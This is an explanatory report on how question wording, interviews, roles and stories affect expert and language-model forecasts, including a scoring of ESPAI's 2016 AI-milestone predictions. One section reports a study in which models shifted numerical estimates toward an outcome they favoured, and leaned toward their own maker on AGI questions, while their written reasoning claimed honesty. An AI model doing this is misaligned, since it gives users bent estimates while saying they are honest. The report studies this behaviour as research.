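Experts' estimates also seem to depend on whether they answer in person. Energy researchers pooled 16 elicitations, with 169 experts, on what nuclear power, biofuels, bioelectricity, solar power and carbon capture would cost in 2030. Experts who answered in person were less certain than those who answered online or by mail, but they gave lower best-case estimates, meaning the cost they saw a 10% chance of falling below. Academics and public-sector experts were less certain than experts in private companies. In a separate comparison of five solar power studies, with 65 experts, those interviewed in person also expected lower costs.

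A cost forecast becomes a timeline if experts estimate when the cost will fall below some level. A lower best-case cost then means an earlier year by which the chance of reaching that level is 10%. If the same pattern held for AI, interviews would produce timelines in which the probability starts to rise sooner and is spread over more years than in ESPAI, which collects its answers online.

These comparisons were between separate studies, and teams that travel to meet experts may also choose different experts or explain the questions better. The comparisons show how the forecasts differed, but not which were more accurate.

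### How past forecasts turned out

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts of energy costs by experts and by statistical models against costs observed in 2019. The models' medians were closer to the observed costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. Both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

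*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind energy costs fell far more in five years than experts had predicted in 2015. By 2020, experts expected future costs to be 50% lower than those predicted in the 2015 survey.

Forecasts of commercial success can instead be too optimistic. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that only four of 40 breakthroughs predicted by MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had passed $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years. A 2002 paper judged more than 40% of the technology forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 to have been successful. The comparison favors Kahn and Wiener because their forecasts had 35 years to come true and did not have to meet a sales target.

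The two kinds of error are compatible, because a technology already on sale can get cheaper faster than experts expect, while most new inventions never find a large market. AI milestones such as HLMI are about feasibility, so sales are a poor guide to them. Falling costs are also an imperfect guide, because wind turbines already worked in 2015 and the open question was their price.

Studies find overconfidence more consistently than optimism or pessimism. In 1992, Russo and Schoemaker reported that when professionals in advertising, oil and money management gave ranges they were 90% or 95% sure contained the right answer, the ranges typically contained it only 40% to 60% of the time. Anderson and colleagues found much the same for the Olympics question, where 39% of the company staff and 47% of the students gave 90% ranges that contained the true figure.

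Expertise does not reliably make people better at judging their own uncertainty. Önkal and colleagues found that experts tended to predict exchange rates better than well-informed novices did, but the experts' 90% ranges contained the outcome no more often than the novices' ranges.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, argue that people can give well-calibrated probabilities if they know the subject, can learn from results and answer in a familiar format. American weather forecasters meet all three conditions, and for some kinds of weather their probabilities have been more accurate than those from statistical methods. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week but were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands occur, apparently because they had no reason to pay attention. Technology forecasters may wait decades to find out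 whether they were right.

Wright and colleagues say that when experts cannot learn from results, an analyst can only make sure that the experts' probabilities are coherent. But two of the researchers' own earlier studies found no relationship between how coherent people's probabilities were and how well calibrated they were. Removing a contradiction from an expert's timeline therefore gives little reason to expect the dates to be more accurate.

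### Adding experts on the wider context

Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, propose a remedy for ranges that are too narrow. They would combine the judgments of technical experts with those of people who know about public policy and how technologies spread, and repeat the exchange. Applied to the price of Ana's robot, it might go like this:

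1. Ana gives an 80% range of 2030 to 2040 for the year when the robot first costs less than a used car.
2. Specialists in product safety, trade and household spending tell her what could speed that up or slow it down, such as a tariff on motors or a subsidy for home care.
3. Ana revises her range to 2028 to 2046 and explains which of these factors she took into account.
4. The specialists respond to her revision, and the exchange continues until nobody has anything to add.

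Savage and colleagues tested part of this idea in a pilot study. Some forecasters received briefings on policy, economic and social factors, while others had no help. The briefed forecasters gave wider ranges.

A standard score for ranges shows when widening pays off. For an 80% range from l to u, it adds the width to ten times the distance d by which the outcome misses the range:

score = (u − l) + 10 × d.

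Lower scores are better. If the robot reaches the price in 2035, Ana's first range scores 10 and her revised range scores 18. If it does so in 2044, the first range misses by four years and scores 10 + 10 × 4 = 50, while the revised range still scores 18. If these were the only two possible years, the revision would improve her expected score whenever the chance of 2044 was above 20%.

Experts' ranges miss so often that most would probably benefit from some widening, but the direction matters. A briefing for the wind experts of 2015 that covered only obstacles, such as planning rules and local opposition, might have stretched their ranges toward higher costs, when the experts needed to allow for lower ones.

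## Language models given roles and stories

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to answer whatever text it receives. It is a convenient subject for experiments on wording. Once Ana gives a year for her robot, she will remember it when someone asks for a probability. A model carries nothing over between separate queries, so a researcher can ask it the same question in dozens of wordings. The researcher can also ask about events that happened after the model's training data ended and score the answers immediately, since the outcomes are already known.

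These experiments show how much roles and stories change the estimates of language models, which people increasingly use for forecasting. They do not show how experts think, because a model told to answer as a sceptical engineer produces the kind of text such engineers have written. Only an experiment on engineers can show whether they would shift their estimates in the same way.

### Telling a model that it is an expert

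Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts (the text a user sends to a model). The plainest asked for a probability, and the other 37 added or changed an instruction. Four models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were settled in December 2024.

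A prompt that began "You are a highly accurate superforecaster, known for making well-calibrated predictions" improved the Brier score by 0.001; the models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227. A longer version of the role, tested on six models, improved the score by 0.002. Neither change was distinguishable from zero, although the margin of error allows for a real change of about 0.01 in either direction.

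The short version of the role made the forecasts more extreme without making them more accurate. The average forecast stayed at 45.3%, but the average distance from 50% grew from 13.4 to 17.1 percentage points.

Other instructions had these effects (a negative number is an improvement):

| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
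| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Imagine that the event has happened, then that it hasn't, and explain each | −0.008 |
| Break the question into parts and combine the estimates | +0.008 |
| Start from a probability and update it with each piece of information | +0.030 |
| Write five answers and choose the best | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the two harmful effects at the bottom of the table were statistically significant. A simpler analysis also found significant gains from the two instructions at the top, which resemble the outside view, but it did not account for several answers concerning the same question. The instruction to imagine both success and failure barely moved the average forecast, to 46.9%, but this does not test whether imagining success alone would raise an estimate.

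The choice of questions may have hidden some effects. One question asked whether it would be warmer at a French weather station on 15 December than a week earlier, which is close to a coin toss, so no role would improve the forecast.

### A panel of 2,368 personas

In *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025), giving GPT-4o expert descriptions fuller than a one-sentence role did not measurably improve the accuracy of its forecasts. The study used 2,368 descriptions of experts on the European economy. The model answered the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters as each expert, for 50 rounds from 2013 to 2025. For comparison, it also answered each round 100 times without a description.

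Hansen and colleagues studied a similar American survey earlier and found that roles did help. They based the role descriptions on the real panelists' education, employers and jobs, and the forecasts were less accurate without these descriptions. Both results could be right, because details of a real person's career may give a model more information than a generic description. These details might also help the model recall forecasts that the person had published, in which case the gain would come from memory instead of better judgment.

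The personas' forecasts in the European study varied far less than the human forecasters' did. In a typical round, the standard deviation of forecasts for the next year's inflation was 0.041 percentage points among the personas and 0.243 among the human forecasters. At least half of the personas typically gave exactly the same figure.

Averaging the personas' estimates gains little because the personas agree so closely. Averaging across a whole panel reduces the squared error by the square of the standard deviation, which is 0.243² ≈ 0.059 for the people and 0.041² ≈ 0.0017 for the personas, about 35 times less. The average of all 2,368 personas' estimates is therefore hardly more accurate than a single persona's estimate.

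The design probably explains some of the agreement. Iadisernia and Camassa kept only personas with neutral descriptions and dropped, for example, an economist described as optimistic about American growth. They also gave every persona the same press release and economic figures, whereas real forecasters use different data and methods.

But models also vary less than people when judging everyday events. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected 210 simple inferences, such as that crops perished after a drought. At least 25 people rated how likely each one was, and eight models rated each one 30 times. The models' answers almost never varied as much as the people's, and the models rarely gave a likelihood near the middle of the scale. This is not surprising, because 30 answers from one model are more like one person answering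 30 times than like answers from 30 people. Repeating a question to a model therefore cannot show how much experts disagree.

### Stories set in the future

In 2023, telling a story seemed to turn a model into a much better forecaster. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, used two versions of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021, and asked about events of 2022. For the Academy Awards, a direct prompt listed the nominees and asked who was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. The newer version, GPT-4, named the actual winner in these shares of 100 trials:

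| Award | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Best supporting actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best supporting actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best picture | 2% | 18% |

Much of the improvement came from GPT-4 naming a single nominee more often. When asked directly about the best actor, it named one nominee in only 26 trials and was right in 19 of them, or 73%. In the other trials it declined to predict or listed several people. For the best actress, it named one nominee in 59 trials and was right in 13, or 22%, so the story's 42% reflected better accuracy as well as more answers.

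The story also produced confident mistakes. When the older model, GPT-3.5, wrote the scene, the presenter announced the wrong supporting actor, J. K. Simmons, in 83 of 100 trials. Because the scene ends with an announcement, the model has to supply a name whether or not there are good grounds for one.

Both versions refused every direct request to predict American inflation and unemployment. They supplied numbers when asked to write a speech in which Jerome Powell, the head of the central bank, looked back on the year's figures. GPT-4's inflation figures were closer to consumers' expectations than to actual inflation. Adding true, relevant information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine to the prompt made the model's figures less accurate.

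Pham and Cunningham suggested that a story gets around OpenAI's restrictions on giving advice, or that telling one helps the model combine what it has learned. The training data may instead have contained some of the results. To check, they asked the models for unpredictable facts, such as winning lottery numbers and the last four teams in a college basketball tournament, and the models failed. The low score for best picture is also evidence against this, since a model trained on reports of the ceremony would probably have named that winner too. Still, picking the right supporting actor 100 times out of 100, six months before the ceremony, looks too certain for a forecast. But GPT-3.5's repeated choice of Simmons shows that a story can produce such uniform answers even when the results are not in the training data.

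The 100 trials also make the evidence look stronger than it is. They measure how consistently a model gives an answer, but each award has only one outcome, so the table contains five tests of accuracy, not 500.

In a much larger test, stories made forecasts worse. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models 464 Metaculus questions about events in the second half of 2024, along with news summaries. The direct prompt described the model as a superforecaster. The story prompt requested a conversation between two famous forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, set on the date when the answer became known. It specified that they were never wrong, because the models otherwise sometimes wrote scenes in which the two regretted a bad prediction.

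On the main set of 334 questions, 11 of the 12 models had worse Brier scores with the story than with the direct prompt. The score of OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model with the direct prompt, worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. GPT-4o's went from 0.188 to 0.194, a difference that could be due to chance. On the other 130 questions, for which Lu had collected the news on the day each question opened, 10 of the 12 models did worse with the story. It also made two Claude models too cautious, so that they gave a probability of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time.

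Lu's study was not an exact repetition of the 2023 work, because the prompts, models and questions all differed. But Lu's models answered direct questions, and the story no longer gave an advantage. That favours the explanation that the story helped in 2023 mostly by getting around refusals. If stories generally helped models use what they had learned, they should have helped Lu's models too.

Stories can influence what models do as well as what they predict. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) had three models play investigation games with the same structure but different plots, about a disease, a computer fault or a theft. The plot explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how the models gathered information as their assigned personality did. The games involved no forecasts, but the results suggest that a prompt's setting can matter more than the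 role it assigns.

### When a model favours an outcome

A prompt can also change an estimate by making one answer more desirable. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet in which an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and any other estimate would send it to a bad one. In half of the cases, the causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so if the bet had no effect, about half of the estimates would send money to the good cause. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 about 58%.

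This shift is clearly an error, because a bet cannot change the number of spots on a giraffe. Delphi panelists who expect what they want, by contrast, may be partly right. Users may not notice the error. In their written reasoning, Claude models often said they would give an honest estimate while revising the number until it fell on the side with the good outcome.

Betley and colleagues also asked models about AI itself. A user showed the model a post arguing that language models will not lead to AGI, and asked how likely it was that any company would reach AGI with them. The versions differed only in which company the post tagged. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the post tagged Anthropic, which makes them, than when it tagged another company. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave lower probabilities when the post tagged Google, and OpenAI's models showed no such bias in these questions.

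The tag leaves the event unchanged and gives the model almost no information about it, so this is a framing effect in the strict sense. The cause is less certain. Betley and colleagues infer from the pattern of answers that the model prefers its own maker. But a company's name could also lead the model to draw on different text about AGI, without any preference. Nobody can yet check which version was more accurate. Betley and colleagues describe the biases in their study as often small.

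### Milestone dates and published surveys

The AGI question is about whether language models will reach AGI, not when. A test on dates could give both framings to the same respondent, which ESPAI can't do. Suppose a model gives 2045 as the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance, and the researcher asks in a separate query for the probability by 2045. If the answer averages 30% over many repetitions, the model's answers are inconsistent, and sampling different people cannot be the reason. The researcher could then repeat the test with the model in the role of an engineer or an investor. Measuring accuracy would require narrower milestones with deadlines that have passed since the model's training data ended.

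Such a test would have to account for models having been trained on the surveys. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the ESPAI question about extinction caused by AI advances. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for AI researchers asked the same question.

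Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. But the models did not simply copy the researchers' median of 5%. Kauk used only one wording, so the study does not show how framing affects the answers. If models do repeat published surveys, someone who averages a model's timeline with ESPAI's may be counting the same researchers twice. Newly written milestones would make a test of framing more informative, because the model would have no published date to repeat.

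## Comparing the estimates with what happened

In the preprint of the 2023 ESPAI results, Grace and colleagues say they do not know whether asking for years or for probabilities gives more accurate answers. Outcomes could settle the question, because respondents received their wording at random. If one group's answers fit later events better, by more than chance would explain, the wording is the likely reason. The first chance to check came in mid-2026, when the ten-year forecasts from the 2016 round fell due.

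### How to score a wording

A fair test would have four steps:

1. Choose milestones whose deadlines have passed, and write down what counts as reaching each one before looking at any scores.
2. Have judges decide which milestones AI reached in time, without telling them what either group forecast.
3. Work out the probability each respondent gave for the deadline. People who answered in years need a curve fitted to their answers, so the other group should get fitted curves too.
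4. Compare the two groups' average Brier scores (lower is better), and treat each milestone as one piece of evidence. If 250 people forecast the same task, there is still only one outcome.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how accurate forecasts were when respondents gave years and when they gave probabilities. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts, but only those from respondents who gave years. Alexander also used the years when he graded the 2016 and 2022 rounds in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The individual answers from 2023 are public, and Adamczewski has released code for analysing them. However, the earliest date on that round's fixed-years form is 2033, so a test before then would depend on curves fitted to the answers.

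For 2016, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives both groups' medians, which are enough to show the calculation on one task. The task was to answer any easily searchable factual question better than an expert with internet access. Among researchers who gave probabilities, the median was a 50% chance within ten years. Among those who gave years, the median for a 90% chance was ten years. Levermore and Alexander both judge that AI had reached the milestone by early 2023, so the scores are

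(1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 for the probabilities and (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for the years.

The earlier timeline was much more accurate here, but laundry folding could give the opposite result. For the chance that a robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee within ten years, the figure was 55% from the group asked for probabilities and 90% from the group asked for years. If no robot could do it by mid-2026, their scores are 0.30 and 0.81 respectively, where lower is better.

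### Twenty-four tasks at the ten-year mark

For 24 of the 32 tasks, one of the three median years was exactly ten. These tasks allow a direct comparison without fitting a curve:

| Chance within ten years, from the group that gave years | Number of tasks | Average median from the group that gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9% |
| 50% | 15 | 42% |
| 90% | 6 | 51% |

The two groups disagreed most about the tasks that one of them thought nearly certain. On the 15 tasks in the middle row, the group that gave probabilities had a later timeline for seven, the same timeline for five and an earlier one for three. Levermore had already doubted that asking for probabilities always gives later dates. In his sample of ten tasks, he found later timelines for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. He counted transcribing speech as later, but it should count as earlier, because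 the group that gave probabilities gave it a 65% chance within ten years and the other group gave it 50%.

Levermore and Alexander agree that AI had reached eight of the 24 by early 2023. The status of the other 16 in mid-2026 is less clear, but we can calculate the scores for the two extreme cases:

| Average Brier score of the medians | Answers in years | Answers in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
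| The eight tasks reached by early 2023 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| All 24, if AI reached none of the other 16 in time | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| All 24, if AI reached all of the other 16 in time | 0.26 | 0.39 |

Which wording gave better estimates therefore depends on the tasks that are hardest to judge. If AI achieved none of those 16, the answers in probabilities were better. Just three successes would reverse that result: handling phone banking as well as a human operator, folding laundry, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play.

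Scoring group medians is also cruder than scoring individuals. Alexander reports 352 respondents in 2016. Each saw four of the 32 tasks, so at most about 22 people answered each wording of each task. With so few people, some of the gaps between the medians must be due to chance.

### Why the 2016 forecasts looked good and the 2022 ones did not

Levermore judged that AI had reached ten of the 32 milestones by February 2023. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine by then. Their Brier score was 0.21, against 0.25 for someone who says 50% every time.

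He then moved all the forecasts earlier or later by the same factor:

| Change to every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times as soon | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times as soon | 0.29 |

If these results are right, a wording that moved every date earlier or later would have made the 2016 forecasts less accurate, which is evidence against the idea that earlier dates are always better. However, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last probability the experts had given. The median date for a 50% chance of laundry folding was 5.5 years away, exactly his cut-off, so the slightest delay would have lowered that forecast from 50% to 10%. The scores in the table partly reflect such jumps.

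These results also depend on his judgment of whether each milestone was reached. According to a note on the forum version of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, he changed his mind about StarCraft and about explaining a computer's moves in games. These two changes worsened the score from 0.19 to 0.21, about half the effect of making every forecast 1.2 times as long. He acknowledged this uncertainty with a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones reached.

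Alexander also found the 2016 forecasts balanced, with six too early and six too late. But the 2022 forecasts looked terrible to him because nine milestones arrived earlier than the experts' 50% year and none arrived later. For eight of the nine, the experts had given less than a 10% chance of such an early arrival.

The absence of late arrivals is not evidence either way, because no milestone could be late yet. He was writing in 2023, and the earliest 50% year in the 2022 round was 2024. The nine early arrivals are better evidence, although AI had already reached three of those milestones before the survey. If each of the other 29 had a 10% chance of arriving by the time he wrote, about three should have arrived. Six did, but ChatGPT accounted for five of them, so those five should count as closer to one surprise than five separate ones.

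Even so, the experts made mistakes. A program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents thought a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker was about five years away. They may not have heard about the 2019 result, or they may have had a stricter idea of what winning required. Standards also shift in Alexander's own grading. He counts speech transcription and building a 3D model from a video as achieved when grading the 2016 forecasts, but as not yet achieved for the 2022 ones. Counting both as achieved in the 2022 grading would raise the number of early arrivals from nine to eleven.

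Alexander suspects that researchers choose a number of years that sounds suitable for a hard problem, whatever the current year is. The 2016 estimates fit his suspicion. The median wait for a 50% chance was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, even though the tasks ranged from writing simple Python code to winning a five-kilometre race with a two-legged robot. Between 2016 and 2022, the year given for a 50% chance moved later by a median of three years across the 32 tasks. That is halfway between keeping the same dates (no change) and keeping the same waits (six years later).

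If ten years is partly a stock answer, some of the success in 2016 was luck, because ten years happened to be a good guess for many of the tasks. A stock answer might also influence people who give years more than people who give probabilities. That would be a reason to score the two groups separately in every round, since a stock answer that suits one round may not suit another six years later.

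### Mathematics and software since 2023

The 2023 respondents gave much later dates for mathematics than for most software tasks. Their combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments, working from specifications without further human help. They gave AI a 50% chance of proving publishable theorems by around 2045 and of solving a famous open problem by around 2050.

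AI has probably reached the first of these. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. But METR's tasks do not involve building payment sites, and a working site can still have a security hole. A proper test would have a system build the site from specifications without human corrections, then have specialists attack it. Success by late 2026 would be consistent with the forecasts, which gave even odds or better by 2028.

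The mathematics would be a much bigger surprise. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, October 2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so anyone can verify that those theorems follow from their stated assumptions. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

The ESPAI milestone requires a machine to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, and to come up with the theorems as well. Checking a proof in Lean can confirm that it is correct, but cannot show who chose the problem, how much help the model had or whether a top journal would publish the result. To establish that the milestone had been met, independent mathematicians would have to read a sample of the papers, and OpenAI would have to document how the model produced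 them.

The main candidate for the famous open problem is OpenAI's September 2026 claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems concerns these equations, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each problem. The result remains the company's claim until outside mathematicians accept a proof. The October release also includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of objects, but a special case would not solve the Millennium problem, which covers the full conjecture.

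The choice of criterion could change the resolution date by years. The Clay institute awards a prize only after a solution has been published for at least two years and is generally accepted. A surveyor who requires the prize could not count a solution from 2026 until late 2028 at the earliest. The ESPAI question is easier to satisfy, because it requires no prize and the machine can solve any problem from a list of long-standing ones, not necessarily a Millennium problem, as long as it does so without further human input.

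If mathematicians confirm that AI reached both milestones in 2026, it will have done so about 19 and 24 years before the forecasters' 50% years. That would be strong evidence that the 2023 dates for mathematics were too late, but it would reveal little about the effect of the wordings, because the published dates combine both groups' answers. For theorems, the 2016 medians are available for each group. The median chance of success within ten years was only 10% among those who gave years and 5% among those who gave probabilities. If AI reached the milestone within that time, the scores are 0.81 and 0.90, so the group that gave years was slightly less wrong.

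Whether AI reached this milestone in time is open to dispute. OpenAI published its manuscripts a few months after the ten-year deadline. But the survey counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so a judge could reasonably say that AI had reached the milestone before mid-2026.

### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check because the results are usually less open to dispute. On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast was a score of 14%, and AI reached 33%. This supports the view that forecasters underestimate AI, but it is only one benchmark, and it does not show whether a different wording of the question would have changed the forecast.

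The institute's forecasts for the end of 2026 are not yet due. They concern METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the medians were:

| | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year with a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours |
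|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

These answers can't be scored yet, but they are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months takes 1.2 doublings, or one about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, well before the experts' date of 2030. The public's answer for 2026 implies eight hours by about the end of 2027, ten years earlier than the date the public gave.

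Respondents may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. The form of the questions may also have mattered, since respondents gave a level for a fixed date in the first and a date for a fixed level in the second. If so, the effect is the opposite of the one in ESPAI, where fixing the date produces later timelines. The institute could test this by asking one random group for the horizon at the end of 2028 and another for the year in which the horizon will reach eight hours.

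METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, towards the end of the survey period, so people who answered before then lacked information that later respondents had. A fair scoring would separate these groups. It would also need tasks long enough to measure the best models, since METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks.

### Why a forecast date can move later

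On the forecasting website Metaculus, one AGI date seems to have moved later. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's estimates for weak and strong forms of AGI had fallen from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, or roughly 2030, even where the question requires robotics. By July 2026, Metaculus's question list gave October 2032 for the "first general AI system", about two years later than that estimate, and August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which is earlier.

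A later date can look like evidence that progress has been slower than forecasters expected, but a date can also move simply because time passes. Suppose that Ana gives a 30% chance that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2025, 50% by the end of 2026 and 65% by the end of 2028. If it has not arrived by the end of 2025, her probability for 2028 should become

(0.65 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 50%.

Her 50% year moves from 2026 to 2028 even if she learns only that the milestone has not arrived yet. Her original timeline allowed for that possibility, so the two-year change does not show that her original timeline was wrong.

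Strict criteria can delay the date further. According to Alexander, the weaker Metaculus question requires an AI that can pass the SAT (a university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and explain all its choices. It must also pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person. Different systems might each pass one part without any single system passing them all. Or one system could be capable of everything on the list, but nobody runs the full set of tests.

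Suppose there is a 90% chance that a capable system will exist by the end of 2028 and, if it does, a 60% chance that someone will test it properly by then. The probability that the question resolves by the deadline is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. A forecaster who comes to doubt that anyone will run the tests should move her date later, even if her view of the technology hasn't changed. ESPAI's feasibility standard, by contrast, doesn't require a demonstration, so people can argue indefinitely about whether a laboratory could have succeeded if it had tried.

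Some questions, like the one behind the 23% for rapid progress in *Introducing LEAP*, avoid this by resolving on people's opinions. A count of the panelists' votes will settle that question, but the forecast could be exactly right even if the panel is wrong about AI.

Metaculus forecasts are not a reliable standard for judging surveys either. In an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, the site's AI forecasts had an average log score of 0.70 at the time the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all its resolved questions about numbers or dates (higher is better). Alexander reports a similar comparison by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who looked at 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies on the AI questions too, but their advantage there was only about 70% as large. The AI questions may just have been harder.

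### Do early arrivals favour early timelines?

One could argue from these results that experts have repeatedly expected AI milestones too late, so a wording that produces earlier dates corrects their bias. If so, ESPAI should ask researchers for years and disregard the group that gives probabilities.

The experts' revisions support the premise. Portfolio points out that the expected wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. If researchers had kept to the same date, the wait would have fallen only to 37 years. Judged by the 2024 estimate, the 2016 estimate was much too late. The survey team also thinks that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented among the respondents, because those companies publish less than they used to. Respondents elsewhere may learn about new capabilities only when a company releases them.

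But the forecasts did not all err in the same direction. When Levermore and Alexander graded the 2016 task forecasts, they found no overall lean toward dates that were too early or too late, and the quantitative predictions in *AI 2027* expected faster progress than occurred. Levermore found that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics, so a correction that improves forecasts for mathematics or coding could make forecasts for robots worse.

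Forecast errors on narrow tasks also may not carry over to forecasts of machines that can do everything, because full automation arrives only when the last necessary capability does. Suppose Ben expects each of ten necessary capabilities to arrive in ten years, but nine arrive in five years and the tenth takes 30. Nine of his forecasts were too late, but his forecast for the whole set was 20 years too early. Moving that forecast earlier after the first nine arrived would have made it worse.

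Forecasters can agree about the near future but disagree about the more distant one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those with later timelines predicted 2025 developments slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. One year of benchmark scores therefore gave no good reason to prefer either group's date for HLMI. A longer record might, but only if the two groups make different predictions for the years before HLMI.

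The milestones that have resolved are also an unrepresentative sample, because those that arrive early resolve early, while slow ones can remain open for decades. In the 2016 comparison, the answers given in years scored better on the eight tasks that AI had clearly reached. This was almost inevitable, because the higher probability always scores better on a task that AI has reached. Scoring every task at a fixed deadline, including those AI has not reached, removes this advantage.

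Even a complete record could mislead if one error hides another. Write the answer to a survey as

answer = true wait × e × f,

where e is the error in what experts believe and f is the effect of the wording. The answer is exactly right whenever e × f = 1, even if both errors are large. Suppose a milestone is really 20 years away and researchers believe it is 40, so e is 2. If asking for years halves their answer, f is ½ and they say 20. The wording looks perfect.

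Ten years later, the milestone is ten years away, and the researchers have learned enough from events to believe this. The same wording still shortens their answers, so they say five years. It gave accurate answers before only because it offset the researchers' error, and its earlier record would not have shown this. The large revisions to AI researchers' estimates since 2016 suggest that their beliefs may be changing in this way, although nobody knows how much error remains.

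Comparing several rounds could show whether two errors offset each other. That is probably what produced the early success if the answers in years scored better than the probabilities for the 2016 round but worse for the 2023 round. If they scored better in both rounds, and on robotics as well as software, the case for relying on them would be much stronger. The direct comparison for 2023 won't be possible until 2033, when that round's ten-year answers can be checked.
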